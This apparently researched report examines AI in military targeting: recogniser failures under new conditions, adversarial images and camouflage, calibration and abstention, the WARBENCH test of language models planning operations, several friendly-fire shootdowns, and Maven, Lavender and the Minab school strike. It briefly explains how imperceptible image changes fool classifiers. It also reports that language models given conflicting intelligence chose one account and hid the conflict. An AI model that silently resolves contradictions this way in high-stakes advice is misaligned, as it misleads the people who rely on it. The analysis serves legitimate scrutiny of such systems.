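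Researchers can rarely separate causes this neatly outside a simulation. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that modern detectors still lose accuracy in new regions, and that existing tests cannot show why because the place, season and camera tend to change together. *SULAND v2* (2026) found that clutter, shadows and changes of viewpoint caused detectors to miss landmines on the surface, even when drones and ground robots searched at close range.

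Engineers can now close most of the gap in accuracy with images from the new conditions, and a good part of it with substitute images. They have made much less progress with conditions nobody has sampled, which an enemy's new equipment or a sudden war would bring. The US military's work on Chinese ships illustrates both points. It began collecting images on a large scale in 2023 and can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, according to Manson, but accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can disrupt the tracking.

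### Deliberate deception

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that deliberate changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, could make a neural network misclassify it. Other networks trained on different examples often misclassified the same altered images. A network can respond to patterns that people don't see or don't care about, so its classification can change even when an analyst sees no difference in the image.

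This makes ordinary test scores misleading in war. A test measures the average error on natural images, but an opponent chooses which images to present, so the relevant measure is the worst error the opponent can cause. A recogniser that is right on 99% of natural images could still be wrong on every image prepared to fool it. All copies of the recogniser would make the same mistake, as Scharre warned about automated systems generally.

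Conventional camouflage can also hide targets from image recognisers. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged". Training a recogniser on examples of deception makes it harder to fool in those ways, but does not guarantee that it will resist new ones. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence* that robustness methods from civilian industry still need testing against real adversaries, and propose an open benchmark for this between 2027 and 2029.

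### Calibration, warnings and second sensors

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, engineers group a model's answers by stated confidence and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. The 90% group is well calibrated if 90% of its answers are right. In the Air Force test, stated confidence and accuracy differed by about 65 percentage points.

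A common repair is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on a set of labelled images. If the constant is 3, the 94% confidence for both the launcher and the farm machinery in the invented example becomes 61%, so the repair doesn't help tell them apart. The right constant can also change with the conditions, and engineers need labelled images from the new place to find it. With enough of those images, they could retrain the recogniser instead.

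A model's confidence can also be too low to be useful. Lenhard and colleagues counted only detections that a model rated at 25% confidence or more. For one model, 97% of these were right, but it missed 54% of the drones. It had presumably rated some of the missed drones below the cut-off and given others no rating.

A different method, detection of unfamiliar inputs, checks whether an image resembles the training data. In the invented example, the launcher's highest raw score is 12 and the farm machinery's is −2, so the raw scores would distinguish them. Engineers could record the highest score for many familiar images, set a limit that 95% of them exceed, and flag any image below it. That limit would wrongly flag one familiar image in 20. The method also misses any unfamiliar object that gets a high score, as the aircraft did from the drone detectors.

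Researchers have developed more elaborate measures of unfamiliarity. *GEPC* (2026) applied one to satellite-style radar images, using an image-generating model that had not been tuned for radar. Patches of empty sea counted as familiar and patches containing ships as unfamiliar. The test is sensible, but a ship on empty water stands out far more than a new type of launcher among trucks, which is closer to what a targeting system would have to notice. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested networks on a wider range of unfamiliar images, from radar pictures at new angles to household objects and random noise, which is the easiest of these to reject and the least likely to appear on a battlefield.

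A detector that flags unfamiliar images is most useful when only a few images are unfamiliar. If the whole environment is new, as the Philippines was for Maven, a good detector would flag nearly every image. That would be a good reason to stop relying on the recogniser, but it wouldn't help anyone find the targets.

Once a system has a confidence figure, it can abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of answering. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, L the harm from a wrong answer and C the cost of asking a person. The system should answer by itself only when

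(1 − p) × L < C

If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm as asking a person, the system should answer on its own only when its estimated probability of being right is above 99%. This rule works only if the estimate is accurate. A system like the Air Force's would have passed any threshold below 90% while being wrong three times out of four. A very high threshold also sends most cases to people, who may approve them without much thought.

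Two of Lenhard's detectors, neither good enough to guard an airport, show how stricter settings reduce false reports but increase missed drones. The more permissive detector missed 42% of the drones, and 37% of its reports were false. The stricter one missed 54%, but only 3% of its reports were false.

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as a colour camera, a thermal camera and a radar. The system first aligns the data so that they refer to the same point on the ground. It can then feed all the data into one network, or classify the object separately from each sensor's data and combine the results. A drone as warm as the wall behind it may be hard to see with a thermal camera but still visible in colour. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* cites research in which a network that fused several sensors improved detection in fog it had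 not trained on.

The benefit of fusion depends on the sensors failing at different times. A colour camera can't see a drone in darkness, so the system has to rely on the thermal camera alone, even when the drone is also hard to see in infrared. Aligning the images can also fail. Eker and colleagues discarded many pairs of colour and thermal images, most often because the colour image was too dark to match. A fielded system with fixed cameras could avoid some of these failures by measuring the cameras' positions in advance. Fusion also cannot correct a mistake that the sensors share. If every network learned from the same mislabelled vehicle, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right, as it was when two Patriot batteries agreed in 2003.

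### Language models as military advisers

A language model takes in and produces text, so it can combine reports from many sources and recommend how to respond. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how such models help Maven's users interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action, and look for patterns in thousands of detections by image recognisers. A language model can therefore receive a mistaken detection as a statement of fact.

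In *WARBENCH*, published in March 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues tested how nine language models handle military decisions when information is complete, missing or contradictory. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised. Each model played a commander and had to write a plan of action. Other language models graded the plan from 0 to 1 on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops, and used checklists written by three military lawyers to check whether it complied with the laws of war.

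| Model | Plan quality, open or desert terrain | Plan quality, urban | Legal compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.91 | 0.74 | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.71 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.59 | 75.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.39 | 0.16 | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 38.5% |
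| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.11 | 31.0% |

The last three are small models that can run on a laptop without a network connection, which a unit in the field might need. Compressing them to run faster made them worse, and Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%.

All the models also did better on wars between states than on insurgencies. Li and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more about conventional wars, which would make this a case of distribution shift. Insurgencies may also be harder for anyone, but it is difficult to tell without scores from human officers.

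To simulate missing intelligence, Li and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in each scenario. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% of the sentences deleted, 0.74 with 40% and 0.52 with 60%. Beyond 60%, models tended to rely on whatever simple facts were left. If the terrain and the position of civilians were missing but troop numbers were not, they often just compared the numbers. They did not usually become more cautious or ask for more information.

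Contradictory reports lowered scores more than missing details did. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48, compared with 0.74 when the same share was missing. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, whereas a careful analyst would have pointed out the conflict.

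It makes sense that false information does more harm than missing information, because someone can base a plan on it. The size of the difference is less certain, since deleting 40% of sentences may not be equivalent to replacing 40% of details. If false details replaced the true ones, the model may also have had no way to work out what was true. Part of any fall in performance is unavoidable, because even an excellent officer would choose targets less well with less information.

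The grading has weaknesses too. Three of the nine models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also the judges, so they graded their own plans as well as the other models'. Any bias towards their own plans could affect the ranking, but it is less likely to explain the fall in scores under contradictory reports, which happened to every model. Using the lawyers' checklists, five candidate judges agreed with human experts 89% of the time on average, but that check covered only 27 scenarios and concerned legal violations, not the quality of plans.

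Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and the leading companies have since released considerably stronger models. These would probably score higher with complete information, where the large models already did far better than the small ones. Any improvement with conflicting reports is harder to predict. In tests with complete information, letting models reason at length before answering raised legal compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points but plan quality by only 0.02.

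Newer models can also work as agents that search for further evidence, whereas WARBENCH gave each model a fixed text. An agent that could request a new satellite image might resolve a contradiction instead of guessing. Without further evidence, even a more capable model cannot determine which of two equally credible reports is true. The best it can do is identify the conflict and what evidence would settle it, and WARBENCH's marks for plan quality give no credit for that.

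## Shootdowns after sensor and identification faults, 2020 to 2026

Targeting systems that use learned recognisers can fail in new ways, but older kinds of fault still lead to shootdowns. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down an airliner. By Iran's account, they had moved their missile launcher without realigning it. In December 2024 a US cruiser with a faulty identification system fired at two US Navy jets. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three US fighters, and a pilot rather than a computer seems to have made the mistake.

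### A launcher with the wrong heading

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterattack, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but left most of its airspace open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's international airport at 6:12. About three minutes later a missile exploded beside it, and all 176 people on board died.

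The launcher was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. A radar on a vehicle measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system has to add the vehicle's own heading to get a compass bearing:

Compass bearing = vehicle's heading + direction relative to the vehicle

If a launcher's stored heading is wrong, every object on the screen appears rotated around the launcher by the same angle. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), the crew moved the launcher and then failed to realign it with north, which left an error of 107 degrees. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, gives the error as 105 degrees.

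| | True value | On the operator's screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of the airliner from the launcher | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Direction in which it was flying | 309° (northwest) | 52° (northeast) |

(Adding 107° to the true course gives 56° rather than 52°, but the difference is too small to matter.)

The airport was southeast of the launcher and Iraq was to the west and southwest, so the misalignment made an airliner climbing away from the airport look like something flying from Iraq towards Tehran. The operator was right that Flight 752 was approaching, because its normal route took it roughly towards the launcher. The misalignment changed only where the aircraft seemed to come from, but its origin was probably the easiest way to recognise it as an airliner. Thirty airliners had landed at the airport or left it that morning, so almost anything coming from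 there was an airliner. In effect, the operator instead used the base rate for objects coming from Iraq, any of which might well have been an American cruise missile that night, and took Flight 752 for one.

The launcher's misalignment should not have affected the speed or climb it displayed for the aircraft. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a review by officials with access to classified intelligence, concludes that the operator should have been able to tell a climbing airliner from an incoming missile. But the reviewers did not know how precisely this launcher displayed height.

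It is also uncertain whether other checks would have identified the airliner. Russian identification friend or foe (IFF) sets may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, in which case the airliner could not have answered a challenge. The Tor-M1 can carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, although it was dark and lights near the horizon could have interfered. Some countries' crews draw the civilian air lanes on their radar screens by hand. On a misaligned screen, this could have made misidentification more likely, because the airliner would have appeared well outside its lane.

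### Silence from the coordination centre

The operator detected the airliner at 6:13:56. Iran's final report says he tried to notify a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He waited 20 seconds and fired. When the target kept flying, he fired again 30 seconds after the first launch.

Under Iranian procedures, an operator who could not reach the centre and had no order was not authorised to fire. But the launcher could evidently fire without the centre's approval, so preventing the shot depended on a frightened operator obeying the rule.

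The centre probably had the information to correct him. The military had cleared Flight 752 for departure about 20 minutes earlier, and the airliner's transponder was working normally. A successful call might have led the centre to notice the alignment error (Janes, 2020).

It is unclear why the call failed, or whether the operator made it at all. The general in charge of the launchers suggested jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadian government's reviewers found no evidence of jamming and thought an overload more likely, though they noted that an overload should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not reported that it did. If the network was overloaded, the high alert was probably the reason. The alert would then have made the operator quicker to suspect an attack and also kept him from reaching the people who could have told him he was wrong.

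### Iran's final report and Canada's review

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the airliner. In its final report, Iran attributed the crash to the missiles and said its precautions had failed because of an "unanticipated error in threat identifications", as quoted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The report described the operator's mistakes but treated the rest of the military's conduct as outside its scope.

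The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* counts 55 Canadians among the dead. Canada's reviewers could not examine the launcher or question the crew, but they accepted much of Iran's account. They thought it likely that the launcher was misaligned and that the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, and they found no evidence that anyone had planned or ordered the attack. Their main objection was that Iran had explained one man's errors but not why nobody else caught them.

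What happened in the launcher's last hour is disputed. Iran says the crew introduced the error when they moved the launcher 100 metres at 4:54, and then left it on standby until 6:07. Four airliners took off during that time. All four should have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq if the radar was on, but nobody could have seen them on the wrong bearing if it was off.

The reviewers doubted the standby claim because switching off a launcher during the highest alert makes little sense. They also noted that such a short move does not normally require realignment. They concluded that the launcher was probably operating, that its crew had very likely discussed earlier flights with their commanders, and that the commanders had missed several chances to notice the error.

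This is plausible, but the reviewers inferred those conversations from Iran's stated procedures and cited no record of them. It is also unclear under their version why the operator fired at Flight 752 and not at the four airliners before it. The centre may have identified the earlier flights and been unreachable for the last one. Iran's version has a different weakness, because if the launcher was on standby, someone switched it on beside a busy airport without checking that it was pointing the right way. Under both versions, people other than the operator were partly to blame.

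The word "unanticipated" is also hard to accept, because Iran had required military clearance for every departure to keep its air defences from attacking an airliner by mistake. It had considered this danger and rated it "low". After the shootdown, the military repeated its assessment with the actual chain of errors included and again found that the flight had been safe to depart, so it is hard to see what evidence could have changed the result.

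### The cruiser's failing identification system

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Like the Vincennes in 1988, it used the Aegis combat system. The Houthis, a rebel group in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December the Truman's aircraft bombed Houthi targets, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy had expected.

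The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an article on a defence news site, describes several equipment problems that coincided:

- The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. It sometimes displayed old replies, omitted replies in the current encrypted mode, or failed to match them with the radar data that ships and aircraft share.
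- Link 16, the radio network over which aircraft and ships exchange positions and identities, was also unreliable. Air Force Times reports that it failed for about three hours that evening.
- The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- An E-2D radar aircraft overhead, which might have filled the gap, had trouble with its own radar.

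The Gettysburg's crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft were still flying. They had not helped plan the bombing, and the ships' air defense plan had not reached every unit. When the Houthis responded, commanders reassigned some of the bombers to hunt drones. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

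Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were still approaching the carrier. The crew labelled them "unknown" instead of "friendly", then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A jet about to land flies low and towards the carrier, as such a missile would, but is usually much slower. If all the friendly aircraft had really landed, a hostile missile would have been a reasonable guess.

The watch team on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. A missing reply is evidence of a threat only if a friendly aircraft would normally have replied. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

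Odds of a missile, given silence = odds beforehand × P(silence, if a missile) / P(silence, if friendly)

A missile never replies to an identification signal, so the probability of getting no reply from one is 1. Suppose that one in ten approaching tracks is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft.

| Share of friendly aircraft whose replies do not appear | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
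| --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF (identification friend or foe) query is strong evidence that it is hostile only if the IFF system is working. If the system is dead, the silence adds no information, and the chance that the aircraft is hostile stays at the original 10%. The operator sees the same silent track either way, and must know whether the equipment is working to interpret it. Patriot crews in 2003 had already met friendly aircraft that did not answer, but on the Gettysburg the fault was in the ship's own system, so it could affect the identification of every aircraft the crew looked at.

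### Two missiles in about a minute

The first Super Hornet had been refuelling other jets. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, its two airmen saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

Another Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, was about a minute behind them. Its crew saw the explosion, then saw a second missile turn toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet after its motor burned out, then fell into the sea. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

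Other people had noticed the mistake by then. The carrier group's legal officer saw friendly markings appear on a track the crew had labelled a cruise missile. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, one of the officers supervising the defence, gave no order to stop firing.

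The five-minute delay probably did not cause the loss of the first jet, since the warnings seem to have come only after the cruiser had fired. A very quick order might have stopped the second missile. The actual order came too late to help either of the first two jets, and it left the third without the protection of a formal order for those five minutes.

### The captain's decision and the fleet-wide fault

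The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him and "neither responsible nor prudent". But it also found that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him, that he had little awareness of the situation, and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command in January 2025 and has not published what other penalties it imposed.

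Information about the IFF faults was available to the captain only in the sense that he could have found it out. Several members of his crew knew that the system often failed, but that knowledge had not reached the people on watch. It seems fair to blame a captain for not ensuring that it did, but that criticism applies more to the weeks before the shooting than to the final decision. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, also accepted some responsibility. He wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from the poor condition of the equipment and the group's lack of practice together. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

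The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when something looks wrong), and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16.

Officials were more open about the equipment when they spoke to reporters. One said the Navy had found the IFF problem on other ships and that it was "not just a cruiser issue". According to TWZ, the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults across the Aegis combat system, so the IFF repair alone may have cost much less.

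More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the faulty software did not lead all of them to shoot down their own aircraft. This suggests that good procedures could usually compensate for the fault, as the Navy's summary implies. But other crews were relying on the same defective check, which replacing the Gettysburg's captain could not fix, and a second ship asked to confirm an identification might have been missing the same reply.

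### Three American fighters over Kuwait

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war that the United States and Israel had begun against Iran, three US F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the fighters by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

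Many people at first suspected a ground-based missile battery. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited sources who said that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in another TWZ article, attributed all three losses to a single F/A-18. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the F/A-18's pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

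The physical evidence fits the account of a single F/A-18. Videos appeared to show one F-15E spinning down with its tail fins missing, and a former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested small, heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. But *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still described the account as uncorroborated. Central Command opened an investigation, but neither it nor Kuwait appears to have published a result by early December 2026.

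In June, Iranian state television showed three men, introduced as pilots, who said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait at less than 50 feet, bombed an American base, and caused so much confusion that a Kuwaiti jet attacked the F-15Es. Central Command's mention of Iranian aircraft gives this account some support. However, the men said the raid took place on the second day of the war, and the shootdown happened on the third, Kuwait time. They also had an obvious reason to claim credit.

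If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, no automatic system chose the targets. Under the usual procedure, the pilot decides whether to fire after challenging the other aircraft by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, flying close enough to look at it. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. The former pilot thought the F-15Es would have been hard to mistake for Iranian aircraft, and that a missing IFF reply alone would not have justified an attack.

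Three independent mistakes in a row would be very unlikely, so one mistaken belief about the group probably led to all three shootdowns. A person who has already decided what the aircraft are can repeat an error, just as copies of a program do. The Gettysburg's crew likewise targeted three jets in a row.

Nine months later, another American fighter was lost in the same war zone. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command as saying the pilot ejected on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) reports that Central Command gave this explanation two days after the crash.

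### Who could have corrected the mistake

If the reports from Kuwait are correct, a person decided to fire in each of the three main cases. The evidence against firing was in a different place in each case.

| | Flight 752 | USS Gettysburg | Kuwait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the equipment reported | An approaching aircraft, on a bearing wrong by more than 100° | Aircraft without a friendly identification | Not public; perhaps no IFF reply |
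| Contrary evidence | Military clearance, a working transponder, the climb | Jets due to land, known IFF faults, calls to stop | The look of an F-15E and the absence of hostile manoeuvres |
| Who could have used it | The coordination centre, and perhaps the operator | The captain, the watch team and the carrier's staff | The Kuwaiti pilot, and perhaps ground controllers |

A better communications link might have saved Flight 752, because people elsewhere knew about the flight and could have told the launcher crew. The Gettysburg already had much of the necessary information on board. An IFF display that distinguished "no reply" from "equipment not working" would have given it to the watch team without relying on anyone to pass it on. Neither remedy would do much for a pilot who can see the other aircraft and still misidentifies it. That pilot needs more time, better training in recognising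 aircraft, or a stricter rule about looking before firing.

Crews can also use friendly and civilian aircraft to test their equipment. A crew that knows when an airliner is leaving a nearby airport can check that it appears in the right direction. A ship's crew can send an IFF challenge to a jet they have just watched take off from the carrier. If no reply appears, they learn that the IFF is faulty before an unknown aircraft arrives. The Iranian crew had four such opportunities in the 80 minutes before Flight 752 took off, if their radar was on.

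## AI-assisted target selection from Somalia to the Minab school strike, 2017 to 2026

The planners of a bombing campaign choose many of their targets, such as buildings, weeks or years ahead. This gives them much more time to check than the crews in the recent shootdowns, who had seconds or minutes to judge a moving aircraft. But planners depend on stored records, which can go out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A US database still listed the building as a military site.

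US forces had chosen their targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, and people who know about the strike disagree on whether the software contributed to the mistake. Maven had been in use for eight years, and its earlier record shows why such questions are hard to settle.

### How a target passes through Maven

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) recounts that Google withdrew from the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after protests and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System collects data from drones, satellites, radar and written reports in one display. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be vehicles or people.

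The software can then suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them, based on factors such as the munitions and fuel required. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. A commander still decides whether to attack, so Maven is a decision-support system.

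Some targets enter Maven because a recogniser has found something previously unknown, such as a truck on a road. Others are buildings that have been on a military list for years. Albergotti reports that AI mostly helps with moving or unknown targets. A listed building already has coordinates and a label, and the danger is that the label is wrong. The recognisers' measured accuracy is therefore little help in judging strikes on listed buildings.

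Maven also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Accounts of Claude's part in the Iran war differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. The Times account fits better with Albergotti's description of a model that summarises documents. "Suggest" and "create" may also refer to the same step in the two accounts.

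### The vehicle near Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two farm labourers were driving their friend Barakat home from work at an olive press. American helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing the two labourers. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

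Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book about the project. Most American surveillance focused on the compound, and the military's human observers missed the vehicle, but Maven detected it. The ground commander then called in the attack.

As far as anyone has reported, the recogniser correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not show who was inside. When a recogniser finds objects that people miss, commanders have more to judge and often lack the knowledge to judge it. The three men might have reached home if Maven had missed the vehicle too, though the same detection could have saved American lives if fighters had been driving to rescue al-Baghdadi.

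Nobody has published what the commander knew or believed about the vehicle. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept, an American news site, published Shabibi's attempt to examine a whole campaign. Maven's recognisers arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars had already recorded strikes in Somalia attributed to US forces, along with a minimum number of civilian deaths, so Shabibi compared the two years before Maven with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike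 can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

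The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes were harmful (one in seven), compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the true share of harmful strikes had been the same in both periods, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. But chance can't plausibly explain the increase in the total number of strikes.

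Any of several other changes could have made strikes more frequent or more dangerous, even without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

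The rule change also came during Airwars' "before" period, so that period includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Starting the comparison after the rule change would isolate Maven's effect better but leave only a few months of strikes to compare with.

Airwars' counts have changed over time. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported an Airwars estimate of 71 to 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007. At the time, US Africa Command had acknowledged two. The newer minimum of 79 for two years is higher than the older minimum for the entire campaign, so Airwars must have added cases or changed how it counts. The comparison between periods is still unbiased if Airwars missed the same share of deaths in both, but that is hard to check.

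Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, which also do not show that AI increased the harm from each strike. Faster targeting may still have contributed to total harm by making more strikes possible. Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, and a tool that halved the deaths per strike would still increase total deaths if it tripled the number of strikes. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no figures.

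A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and may not always know. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI.

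### Lavender and the 20-second review

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described how people reviewed suggestions from Lavender, a program that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned the characteristics of known members and searched for other people who shared them. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

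According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 10% were not militants. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles.

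If the 10% error rate applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have reviewed all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Many of them would have been men, so confirming that someone was a man would have caught few of these mistakes. In the phone cases, the record was out of date, since the link to a militant had been true of the previous owner.

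The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute could be partly about wording, because a database that ranks people by their similarity to militants might fit both descriptions. The disagreement about review is more serious, because a 20-second check that the target is male isn't an independent examination. Either the officers' account is wrong or some officers did not follow the rules. No outside investigator has settled the matter.

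### The school at Minab

Public evidence shows what stood at the site in Minab more clearly than it explains the decision to attack it. US databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The Decoder, the building that became the school was formerly classified as a naval facility. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had separate entrances and walls dividing it from the base next door. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

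Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, and they apparently went where planners had sent them. The New York Times examined satellite images, social media posts and verified videos, and found that a precision strike had severely damaged the school at about the same time as attacks on the naval base.

Estimates of the death toll differ, but most of the victims were children. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave the highest figure, at least 175, in March, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) put the toll at over 170 in May. Later figures are lower. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis from November, gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while Torpey reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

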